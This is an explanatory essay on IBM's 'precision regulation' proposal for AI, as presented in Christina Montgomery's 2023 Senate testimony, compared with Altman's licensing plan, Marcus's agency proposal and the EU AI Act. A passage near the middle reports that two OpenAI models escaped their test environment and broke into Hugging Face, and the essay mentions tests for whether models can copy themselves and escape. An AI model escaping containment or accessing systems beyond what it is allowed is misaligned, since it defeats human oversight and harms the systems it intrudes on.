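# Christina Montgomery's May 2023 Senate testimony and IBM's case for "precision regulation" of AI

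## What was the May 2023 hearing, and why was IBM there?

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee spent almost three hours asking three witnesses how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longtime critic of the methods behind current AI systems; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses. IBM calls this approach "precision regulation". She was the only witness who said the country did not need a new AI agency.

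Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the eleven-member Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Blumenthal called the session the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Four senators from the wider Judiciary Committee also attended, including its chair, Richard Durbin, and its top Republican, Lindsey Graham.

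Hawley remarked that nobody could have held such a hearing a year earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. GPT-4 is a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Later in March, an open letter that eventually gathered thousands of signatures urged AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

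Blumenthal opened with a recording of what seemed to be his own voice, warning about technology that "outpaces regulation". Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. The result was bland and quite plausible. He said he worried that the same tools could have been used to fake his endorsement of a Ukrainian surrender.

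Social media came up even more often than ChatGPT. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said, and Durbin, Graham and Chris Coons of Delaware made similar admissions. Much of their regret was about Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Graham described a mother who complains three times to a company that its app is being used to bully her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Altman and Marcus both thought the comparison with AI was imperfect. Marcus pointed out that a chatbot generates content, while a platform reproduces it. Neither he nor Altman wanted Section 230's immunity to extend to AI.

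Graham himself proposed licensing. A company would need a government permit to develop or release certain AI models, and the government could revoke it. He compared this to the permission needed to build a nuclear power plant.

This history explains why Durbin found the witnesses strange. He could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he asked Montgomery what had changed. She answered that trust is IBM's "license to operate" and that the company had been calling for precision regulation for years.

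### Montgomery and the AI Ethics Board

Montgomery is a lawyer who had spent nearly three decades at IBM. The Aspen Ideas Festival's *Christina Montgomery*, a speaker biography from 2023, lists posts as managing attorney, cybersecurity counsel and corporate secretary to the board of directors. As chief privacy and trust officer, she ran IBM's privacy programme worldwide. She stayed at IBM until May 2025, when General Motors hired her for a similar job, as Bloomberg Law reported in *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025).

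She also sat on two outside bodies relevant to her testimony. One was the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of 27 experts who advise the president; she was appointed in April 2022, according to a profile by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022). The other was the AI commission of the Chamber itself, which is a business lobby. In March 2023 the commission published a report calling for a "risk-based regulatory framework" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). The Chamber sent the report to the Judiciary Committee for the hearing, along with a statement opposing any pause in innovation, which is reproduced on the Chamber's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The Chamber therefore already supported the general direction of Montgomery's proposal. OpenAI, the other company testifying, took the more unusual position by asking for licences.

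Montgomery co-chaired IBM's AI Ethics Board. Her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), describes the board as reviewing proposed uses of technology, promoting good practice, training staff and representing the company in outside discussions of AI ethics. A network of ethics contacts across the company supports it. In *Congressional Testimony on AI Ethics* (2024), a video for IBM's AI Academy, she listed the board's members as lawyers, policy and communications people, human resources staff, researchers, sellers and product teams. The board therefore brings together people who want to ship a product and people who might object to it. Her list includes no one from outside IBM.

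She gave the senators one example of the board's influence, writing that the board had been "central" to IBM's decision to withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition and analysis products because of the technology's risk and the public debate about its use. This is IBM's own account, but if it is accurate, the board helped bring about a costly decision.

IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition is a slightly awkward example, though, for a witness arguing that rules should follow uses. IBM gave up the general-purpose product rather than continuing to sell it only for acceptable uses. Montgomery's argument concerned the law, and a company may be more cautious about its own products than it wants the law to be about everyone's. Still, the case suggests that IBM had once found a general-purpose tool hard to police use by use.

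### What IBM sells

IBM's customers are businesses and governments. Its AI products at the time helped companies run supply chains, modernise electricity grids and detect fraud. Montgomery wrote in her statement that IBM "is not a consumer-facing company". OpenAI, by contrast, had released a chatbot to the general public.

On 9 May, a week before the hearing, IBM (2023) announced watsonx, a set of three products for companies that want to build or adapt AI systems. The first, watsonx.ai, would offer foundation models, including IBM's own and thousands from the open-source company Hugging Face. The second was a data store. The third, watsonx.governance, due later that year, would document how a client's AI systems worked, help protect customer privacy, and detect bias and "drift" (changes in a model's behaviour over time).

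Montgomery asked Congress to require documentation and tests for bias when IBM was about to sell a toolkit for documentation and bias detection. In a post on its community site that November, IBM (2023) told customers that the points she had raised about transparency, bias and risk could all be "managed and addressed with watsonx.governance".

The proposal was probably not simply a sales pitch, since IBM had published its case for precision regulation in 2020, three years before watsonx. Montgomery was also open about the commercial side, and her statement calls good governance "good business". But IBM did have a commercial interest, and it has grown. By the first quarter of 2026, IBM's AI business brought in more than $4 billion a year in recurring revenue, as Millward reported in *IBM CEO Krishna* (2026). Rules that made companies document and test their AI would create demand for IBM's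 software and consultants. Licences for the most capable models might have burdened both IBM as a developer and the smaller developers whose open models it offered to clients.

IBM's business model also shaped Montgomery's answers, sometimes leaving her with little to say. When Hawley asked about AI systems that learn from personal data and then compete for people's attention, Marcus predicted highly targeted advertising. Montgomery replied that IBM was an enterprise company, "not consumer focused", and did not really operate in that area, then turned to IBM's fact sheets on its models' training data. Alex Padilla of California asked how companies were making sure their models served people who speak languages other than English. She talked about bias in general. When he asked again about language, she began by saying "we don't have a consumer platform", then added that IBM helped clients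 deploy models in many languages.

Durbin got a similar written reply when he asked how to deploy AI without worsening children's mental health. In her *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), dated 5 June, Montgomery described IBM's exposure to consumer products as "limited". She said that rules to protect children should fall on the organisations "actually deploying AI systems that interact with individuals", and that Congress should pass a national privacy law. Both suggestions are defensible, though the first would leave most of the duty with companies other than IBM.

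She was firmer about elections. She told Coons that disclosure of data and performance should be compulsory for any algorithm used in that setting, and that companies should answer for AI that spreads election misinformation whether or not Congress created an agency. Her other examples of risky uses were decisions on credit, housing and employment, which are made by banks and large employers, exactly the kind of customer IBM has. She was therefore calling for regulation that would affect IBM's own business as well as fields like elections, where it does hardly any.

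### The 7,800 jobs

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley listed the harms he had heard about, starting with lost jobs. He said this was not speculative, and that he thought IBM had announced it was "potentially laying off 7,800 people", a third of its "non-consumer-facing workforce", because of AI.

The figure came from an interview that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had given two weeks earlier. Ford (2023), in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, reported that IBM expected to suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as human resources. IBM had about 26,000 people in roles that did not deal with customers. Krishna said he could "easily see 30% of that getting replaced" by AI and automation within five years, which works out to about 7,800 jobs. A spokesperson added that part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left.

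Krishna had made a forecast about roles over five years, and IBM had announced no such layoffs. The company also disputed the talk of a hiring freeze, telling the trade publication CRN that it had no "blanket hiring 'pause' in place" (*IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*). IBM was cutting about 5,000 jobs that year under an earlier, separate decision, but it had hired about 7,000 people in the first quarter.

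Hawley's claim was not outright wrong, because he said "potentially", and his underlying point was fair. Montgomery's written statement repeated IBM's principle that AI should "augment, not replace, human expertise and judgement", but her chief executive had just used the word "replaced" about thousands of jobs. Earlier in the hearing, when Blumenthal asked about employment, she had conceded that "some jobs will transition away" and moved on to IBM's training programmes, including a pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. She did not mention Krishna's forecast then. She did not correct Hawley's version of it later either, but he had gone straight on to another question.

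Two years later, Krishna said AI had taken over the work of several hundred human resources employees, while IBM's total employment had risen because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople (Shibu, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*, 2025). But that November, IBM was laying off thousands of workers (Fore, *IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real*, 2025).

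### The six-month pause

Hawley had gone on to the open letter. He said some 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development, and asked whether they were right.

Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed by then and that they wanted to halt only systems like a future GPT-5, while supporting more research into safe and trustworthy AI. Marcus himself preferred to hold back deployment to about 100 million people until a developer had made a good case for safety. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he thought safety tests and audits were a better standard than a fixed period of time.

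Before the hearing, Montgomery had written, "But neither do we need a six-month pause," because "these systems are within our control today". In her spoken opening remarks, she kept the claim about control but replaced the reference to a pause with a line about not having to "slam the brakes on innovation". Marcus spoke next and called the same systems "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". No senator asked Montgomery to reconcile the two descriptions.

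Her answer to Hawley was even softer. She said "we need to use the time" to put ethics and responsible technology first, "as opposed to pausing development". When he asked whether a pause would help people develop safety standards, she replied, "I'm not sure how practical it is to pause," but said safety protocols should be a priority.

These are different arguments, because a pause is unnecessary if the systems are under control but may still be needed even if it is impractical. Under questioning, Montgomery fell back on the argument that a pause was impractical, which was much easier to defend at the hearing. Blumenthal warned that foreign rivals would not wait, Cory Booker of New Jersey said that "nobody's pausing", and Marcus himself agreed that a halt was unrealistic. He explained that he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem.

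Hawley responded to the word "practical" with a different idea. He doubted that a new agency would stay independent of the companies it regulated, and proposed a private right of action, which lets people harmed by a company sue it themselves without waiting for a regulator to act.

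## What is precision regulation, and what would it require?

As Montgomery said, IBM had wanted precision regulation for years. It set out the idea in January 2020 in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran the company's Policy Lab.

Precision regulation is a kind of risk-based regulation, in which legal duties grow with the likelihood and severity of harm. Governments already regulate food safety, finance and the environment this way. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) says the approach is popular because regulators rarely have the time or money to watch everyone equally, and because industry likes the freedom it gives low-risk companies. IBM also claims that the risk comes from who uses an AI system and how they use it.

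### The 2020 paper

The scheme has three "pillars". Companies should be accountable in proportion to the risk of the application and their own role in it. They should be open about where and how they use AI and why it reaches its conclusions. They should also test for bias before and during use to show that their systems are fair and secure.

Hagemann and Leclerc divided the work between "providers", which contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, and "owners", which train, run or control the models in commercial use. One company could be both. These roles roughly match what Montgomery later called developers and deployers. The match is inexact because the 2020 "owner" might train the model itself, whereas the developer of a foundation model has done most of the training before the deployer gets involved.

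Companies would have five duties:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official who answers for the company's internal rules.
2. Assess the risk. Every provider and owner makes a quick initial assessment. High-risk uses need a detailed one, which the company must document, keep for a minimum period and open to audit.
3. Disclose the system's purpose to consumers and businesses. Companies can keep their source code and trade secrets, and low-risk systems may need no disclosure at all.
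4. Explain conclusions that could seriously affect someone. This requires records of the input and training data, and information for users on matters such as errors and confidence levels.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security, both before sale or deployment and afterwards.

The initial assessment determines how demanding these duties are. A company would consider the harm the system could cause in its intended use, who the end user is, how heavily they rely on the system, and how much it does without human involvement. A model that suggests an answer for an experienced official to check would presumably be rated as lower risk than the same model making decisions alone.

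The fifth duty is weaker than it looks because it relies heavily on companies' goodwill. Hagemann and Leclerc thought governments could get companies to test properly without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". They wanted standards bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, to agree on definitions and good practice, which companies would adopt voluntarily. As an incentive, they suggested liability safe harbours. A company that certified its compliance with recognised standards would get some protection if its system later caused harm. Existing discrimination law would still apply.

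### What changed by 2023

Montgomery listed four elements of precision regulation in her Senate testimony. The first was different rules for different risks. The second was a clear definition of high-risk uses, based partly on the severity and likelihood of harm. The third was transparency, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a human instead. The fourth was impact assessments for higher-risk uses. Companies would have to conduct and document tests of how a system performs and whom it could harm, including tests for bias, and attest that they had done so.

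Much of this comes from the 2020 paper, but the written statement is stricter in several places. The 2020 paper would have let each company judge the risk of its own system. In 2023 Montgomery wanted a common definition, so that a bank could not decide for itself that lending was low-risk. She also wanted the law to require impact assessments, including bias tests. Her footnote to that passage cites the 2020 paper, which said bias testing needed no new AI-specific rules.

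The most important change for the argument is in what companies would disclose. Hagemann and Leclerc asked companies to disclose a system's purpose, while Montgomery asked Congress to make developers disclose technical information about a model's development, performance and training data. She compared IBM's own fact sheets to nutrition labels.

Her statement does not include the safe harbours or a separate duty to explain decisions, although she did mention "explainability" when John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what she would do if she were "queen or king for a day".

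### One model, two uses

Montgomery illustrated the first element by contrasting a chatbot that recommends restaurants or drafts an email with a system that supports decisions such as those about credit. Both could run on the same language model. Suppose a developer supplies one model to a restaurant-listings site, which uses it to build a chatbot, and to a bank, which uses it to process loan applications and recommend approval or refusal to a loan officer. Under the 2023 statement, the duties would be roughly as follows.

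| Duty | Restaurant chatbot | Loan recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | The listings site | The bank, if applicants deal with the system directly |
| Disclose training data and model performance | The developer | The developer |
| Carry out an impact assessment | Nobody | Probably the bank, with information from the developer |
| Test for bias | Nobody | Probably the bank, as part of the assessment |
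| Monitor and retest | Nobody | The bank |

The 2020 paper would require a little more for the restaurant chatbot. Both companies would have to make at least a quick assessment, and they would share responsibility for testing.

The table includes "probably" because Montgomery wrote only that "companies" should assess higher-risk uses, though she assigned continuous monitoring to the deployer. The bank is the natural choice for the assessment too, because it knows its applicants and lending rules. But it did not train the model, so its tests might show that the model recommends refusing people from certain neighbourhoods unusually often without showing why.

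That makes the developer's disclosures important to the bank as well as the public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found developers "overwhelmingly not transparent" and warned that deployers using opaque models could face legal risk if rules placed information duties mainly on them. Montgomery's proposal partly addresses this by putting a duty on the developer too.

A rule about interacting with AI also does not clearly cover a loan applicant if only the loan officer uses the model, because the applicant never interacts with it. The rule would require a notice for someone asking a chatbot to find a noodle bar but might not for someone refused a mortgage. The 2020 duty to explain significant decisions covers the loan applicant much better. The applicant would still have some protection outside the four elements, because US credit law already requires lenders to give reasons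 for a refusal.

### Is AI like a wrench?

Montgomery's written case for regulating uses relies on an analogy with a wrench. In her spoken remarks she kept only the general point that AI "is just a tool", so the senators did not hear it from her. The argument goes like this:

1. People can use the same wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane.
2. The rules for desks and airplanes depend mainly on what those products are for, and not on the wrench.
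3. AI is a tool in the same sense.
4. Congress should therefore regulate the uses of AI and not AI itself.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Aviation rules do require repair stations to calibrate the tools they use to judge whether a part is airworthy, but the purpose is to keep the airplane safe.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has serious defenders. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) calls use "the primary determinant of possible risks" and argues that even a flaw inherent in a model must be judged in context. Hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, is an example. If the restaurant chatbot invents a dish, a customer is disappointed, but if the bank's system invents a missed payment, somebody may lose a house. A rule that treated the two cases alike would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

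But calling something a tool does not determine how the law should treat it. Altman also told the senators that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", but he still wanted licences. Graham used a ladder as his example and pointed out that there are standards for making ladders. Those standards apply regardless of how the buyer plans to use the ladder. A language model also differs from a wrench because it can supply knowledge and skills that its user lacks, including some skills the public may not want widely distributed.

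According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii raised a more practical problem. She said people can ask the same model for a funny joke or for something like election fraud, and she did not see how Montgomery's "use model" would tell such uses apart. Hirono was nearly out of time and moved on to licensing, which she also thought would need a lot of work, so Montgomery did not get to answer.

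She could have said, correctly, that the bank and the listings site are easy to classify and that many AI systems, including those of most IBM customers, resemble them. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is harder to classify because the company offering it has no single intended use to assess. If regulators classify it by the worst thing it might do, almost every general chatbot is high-risk and the regulation is no longer precise. If they classify it by its ordinary uses, they miss the election fraud. They could instead put the duty on the person typing the request, but people who intend fraud are unlikely to comply by filing impact assessments.

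Montgomery's own low-risk example has this problem. A chatbot that can draft an email can draft a phishing email.

### Danger before any declared use

Hirono's case involves a use, but some capabilities could be dangerous before anyone has declared a purpose for the model. Altman's proposal addressed these. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked him how a law should define what it regulates. Altman said the easiest method would be to require strict licensing for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He said this threshold would have to change over time and might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms.

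He preferred thresholds based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to apply but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to help create "novel biological agents" or to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. He had earlier told Kennedy that tests should check whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".

The biological threshold is the strongest challenge to IBM's position. No deployer will declare that it intends to make a pathogen, and a duty on deployers comes too late if a developer openly releases a model that could help make one, or if thieves steal it. The persuasion threshold is much weaker. Advertisers and politicians routinely influence beliefs, and Marcus had cited research, not yet peer reviewed, suggesting that opinionated chatbots already changed users' views. Read literally, that threshold might have covered models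 already on the market, along with the smaller developers Altman said he wanted to spare.

Montgomery's written statement cites *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, a white paper she wrote with Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, and Joshua New of the Policy Lab. IBM's summary of the paper, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, concedes that these models can pose new risks and amplify old ones, but still recommends rules that are risk-based, "technology neutral" and focused on deployers. The white paper asks policymakers to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks carefully. Montgomery told the Senate in her written statement that regulating AI "in a vacuum" would be a "serious error" that would arbitrarily hinder innovation.

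This is a decent answer on bias and hallucination, where the harm depends heavily on the setting. Only the request for careful study really applies to dangerous capabilities, and it does not oblige a developer to do anything. That may have been a reasonable place to start in May 2023. Altman himself told Hirono that licensing was for future models, not for what existing ones could do.

The problem became less hypothetical in July 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed that month that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. A rule that takes effect when a bank or a website deploys a model barely covers an accident in testing.

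### Do disclosure rules already regulate the technology?

Montgomery asked Congress not to regulate "the technology itself", yet she also wanted developers to disclose how they had built and trained their models. In the loan example, the developer would have to disclose this whether its customer is a bank or a restaurant site. Because the duty comes from having made a model, it regulates the technology in any ordinary sense.

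IBM could reply that disclosure supports use-based regulation, because deployers need the information to judge their own risks, and that it does not stop anyone from building a model. Disclosure does differ from a licence in that respect. But IBM would then be distinguishing between requiring disclosure about a model and requiring permission to build one, rather than between regulating uses and regulating technology.

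Her exchange with Kennedy suggests that the second line was hard to maintain even in conversation. When he asked for two or three specific reforms, she began with disclosure of training data and of how a model performs. She returned to the use of AI "in certain contexts" only when he pressed her on "which rules?"

### The European comparison

Coons asked whether the European Union was taking the right direction with its draft AI Act. Montgomery replied that the Act as conceived was "very consistent" with precision regulation, since it regulated "the use of the technology in context". In a later answer to Kennedy, she cited the Act's bans on the most dangerous uses of AI.

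This was a fair description of the Act's original design. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, prohibits some, and imposes strict duties on others. But five days before the hearing, two European Parliament committees approved a draft that added separate duties for developers of foundation models. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) explains that these models needed their own rules because they serve no specific purpose, so the risk classes for applications do not directly fit them. It describes the Parliament's text as the first comprehensive draft on the subject, with requirements that extended to managing training data.

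Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* criticized the Parliament's draft as "one size fits all". It said the draft would treat a powerful new model like a minor improvement to an old one, and would cover models released only for collaborative research. Stability AI published open models and had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but it was objecting to duties attached to models regardless of use, which Montgomery had urged Congress to avoid. Her answer to Coons did not mention these duties.

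The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, kept both kinds of rule. Providers of foundation models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models", must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. This is fairly close to the disclosure Montgomery wanted.

Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. None of Montgomery's four elements covers this. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is in this stricter class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This resembles Altman's compute threshold, but the Act does not require the licence he proposed.

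The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

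The rules closest to IBM's proposal are taking effect more slowly. The EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk uses until December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. In Europe, the restaurant chatbot must already tell users that it is an AI, and the model's developer must account for its training data, but the bank has another year before the Act's high-risk rules apply to its loan decisions.

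## Who would enforce the rules: a new agency, existing regulators or the courts?

In her written statement, Montgomery mentioned neither an AI agency nor a licence for AI models. She asked Congress for rules but said little about who should enforce them. She said she opposed an agency only when questioned, after both other witnesses had endorsed one, and Graham repeatedly interrupted her as she explained why.

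Graham said statutes, lawsuits and agencies were the three time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product. He thought there were no statutes for AI and perhaps some lawsuits, and he wanted an agency.

### The agencies Altman and Marcus wanted

Altman gave Kennedy a three-part plan. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Safety standards would include specific tests for dangerous capabilities that a model had to pass before release. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

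Altman narrowed this proposal in his written answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". He compared such licences to those for banks and drug manufacturers, and admitted that it was still unclear how to define the models or spare smaller firms. He also wrote that sector laws already covered many of the most important uses, including health, finance and education. His agency would therefore have left others to regulate most of the AI systems of 2023 and nearly all of IBM's customers.

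Marcus went further. He asked for a safety review before a product reached something like 100 million people, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines, and for a "nimble monitoring agency" that could recall products afterwards. He told Durbin that the job probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation because the risks were numerous, the technology moved fast and somebody had to coordinate the agencies already involved. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) added that small research releases might need only simple registration. For a large release, the company would have to present a safety case, and outside experts could demand more data.

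Altman's and Marcus's proposals overlap less than they seemed to at the hearing, because Altman's licence depends on what a model can do and Marcus's review depends on how many people will use it. A mediocre chatbot offered to 100 million people would need the review but probably not the licence. A very capable model that was never released could need a licence without requiring a review.

### What Montgomery told the senators

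Graham asked each witness whether there should be an agency to regulate AI. Altman said he would be enthusiastic about one, Marcus said "Absolutely", and Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what already existed. She acknowledged that no agency regulated the technology itself, but said "I don't think so" when asked whether one should.

"So, IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting," Graham replied, and asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools. "Some of them, potentially, yes," Montgomery said, and tried to return to defining risks. Licensing made the split between IBM and OpenAI "crystal clear", according to Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023), published the same day.

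Montgomery's answer was ambiguous. She may have meant permits for the riskiest uses, which would fit precision regulation. But Graham had asked about a licence to *produce* a tool, so even a "potential" yes meant accepting some regulation of the technology. She did not return to licences for AI models in her op-ed the following week or in her written answers in June.

Montgomery returned to the subject of an agency herself while answering a question from Coons about Europe. She did not want to "slow down regulation to address real risks right now", and she said existing regulators had made clear that they could act in their own fields. Three weeks earlier, the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division had done so in a common position. *Joint Statement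 on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, discusses protecting the public from biased AI under laws the agencies already enforced. The warning covered credit, housing and employment, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023). Montgomery gave the same three examples of riskier uses in her written statement.

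Coons objected that these bodies were under-resourced and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, answering "Absolutely" and then "Correct." This was a large concession, since she was proposing to rely on them.

Booker, who disclosed that both his parents had worked for IBM, compared AI to cars, which he said several federal agencies regulate. He asked Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency for AI, and she replied, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, in addition to using existing regulators. She said she would encourage Congress to make sure it understood the technology and had the skills and resources to regulate its uses and follow emerging risks, and concluded, "So, yes."

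With that final yes, she may have been answering her own version of the question. Booker's comparison with cars also supported her case, perhaps more than he intended. The Environmental Protection Agency deals with exhaust fumes and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration with crashes, and the country has managed without one department to regulate cars. But the highway safety agency exists because cars created problems that older regulators could not handle.

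Peter Welch of Vermont, who was about to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission, spoke next. He still counted only "two of the three" witnesses as supporters of an agency. When he asked about the dangers of creating one, Altman worried that it could slow American industry and burden small companies. Montgomery cited the danger of failing to hold companies accountable for the harm they were already causing, "agency or no agency".

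Montgomery's answers all called for existing regulators to use the powers they have first, without waiting for a new institution. But she contradicted herself on what should come next, telling Graham that the country should not have an AI agency and telling Booker that she could absolutely imagine needing one. Read charitably, she may have pictured Booker's agency as a body that would watch for new risks without licensing anybody, since he had described it as doing "monitoring and other things". Or she may simply have been agreeable to a friendlier senator.

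### "Every agency an AI agency"

Montgomery took a much firmer position the following week in an op-ed for The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She wrote that Congress should focus on "making every agency an AI agency" and gave three main reasons.

Her first reason was that a new AI agency would lack expertise. Unlike the Federal Railroad Administration, it would not know railways, so it would have no clear idea how to regulate AI on them. The second was that building a regulator would take years. The third was that another agency would add red tape and complicate existing disputes over who regulates what, while facing the same tight budgets as everybody else. She said these reasons came from historical precedent and not from "corporate self-interest", but the only history she offered was a remark that America's record with new agencies was "checkered".

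Her alternative had four parts:

1. Existing agencies would use their current authority over AI in their own fields. The highway safety agency, for example, would regulate self-driving systems.
2. Congress would give them resources to build up their knowledge of AI, by hiring experts and by working with businesses and universities.
3. An "AI Center of Competence", inside the General Services Administration or the White House science office, would advise the agencies. It would not regulate.
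4. A national privacy law or a separate AI law would give people rights over their data. Nobody should face an important decision influenced by AI unless the use of AI was transparent and came with basic information about the model's training, workings and bias tests.

The fourth part improves on Montgomery's testimony because a rule about decisions *influenced* by AI would cover loan applicants who never interact with the model directly.

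On the day of the hearing, Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, made a similar case for expertise in the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023). She argued that nobody would ask one agency to regulate every human decision, and that regulators need to know an industry to recognise harm in it. This seems right for the bank's loan model, because someone who understands lending is more likely than someone who understands neural networks to notice that the model is using neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

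But neither of the other witnesses had proposed what Montgomery was arguing against, an agency that would take over the regulation of AI on the railways. Altman wanted to license the most capable models, and Marcus wanted an agency that would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in the law. Expertise in trains does not help with testing whether a foundation model can assist someone in making a pathogen, and no existing regulator specialized in that kind of testing.

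Montgomery's best argument is that creating a new agency would delay regulation. That justifies starting with existing regulators, but not relying on them alone. Congress could tell the consumer finance bureau to act this year and still begin building a new agency, as Booker had suggested.

Axios noted that a new agency might struggle with the same staffing and funding problems that existing agencies keep asking Congress to fix. Those problems would be just as bad for Montgomery's plan, which would have dozens of agencies competing for the same AI experts. Her Center of Competence is a sensible response, since small agencies could borrow specialists they could not hire.

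Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, was pessimistic about enforcement. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said Congress could create ten agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He thought one could name five failures for every regulatory success.

Marcus shared Hawley's worry that the companies would capture a new agency. He warned of rules that look impressive, change little and keep out small competitors. A licensing agency might be especially vulnerable, because it would depend on the few companies able to build the most advanced models for information. Montgomery's plan also risks capture, because Hawley was describing existing agencies, and Montgomery wanted those agencies to learn about AI partly from business.

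### The gaps between agencies

The harder problem for Montgomery is AI that no existing regulator covers. *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, a Brookings commentary, argues that sector-by-sector action does not add up to a national policy. Existing laws do apply to AI, but legislators wrote them for an industrial economy, and the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. The proposed agency would identify a risk, work out a code of conduct with industry experts and punish companies that broke it. It would also match its oversight to the danger, treating AI for online games more lightly than AI that affects national security. Montgomery's preference for risk-based regulation therefore does not by itself rule out a new agency.

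Election misinformation shows the gap left by relying on existing regulators. Montgomery called for strict rules on it and told Senator Coons that such issues "span multiple domains". That remark supports having a coordinator more than it supports leaving each regulator to its own field. By June she was asking for "mechanisms for identifying gaps in the existing regulatory system". This was a useful addition, but her advisory centre could only identify gaps, and Congress would still have to fill them.

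Montgomery's own disclosure rule has a similar difficulty. Suppose a developer supplies the same model to a bank, a railway and a restaurant site, and publishes a misleading account of its training data. The bank and railway regulators supervise those companies, not the developer. The FTC could perhaps pursue the developer for deception, but she did not say who would first inspect the model and discover that the account was false.

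*Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (MacCarthy, 2023) describes in more detail how a plan like Montgomery's could work. Mark MacCarthy, who writes on technology regulation, also opposes regulating AI models as such. He would give existing agencies new powers, drawing on proposals by his Brookings colleague Alex Engler. The agencies could require accurate systems, let people correct their data or opt out of automated decisions, and examine training data and the model itself. For harms that no regulator covers, such as manipulation and political misinformation, he wants Congress to pass laws that apply whether or not AI causes the harm.

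This would deal with much of the Brookings objection. But it might still leave five agencies examining the same foundation model, each for a different purpose, and none would be responsible for stopping a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Montgomery's case against a single regulator is convincing for lending, hiring and self-driving cars, but weak for the small number of models that Altman wanted to license.

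### Could people sue?

Hawley distrusted agencies, so he favored enforcement through the courts. "We'll just open the courthouse doors," he said. He wanted Congress to let anyone harmed by generative AI sue in federal court, including people given false medical or election information, and to allow class actions.

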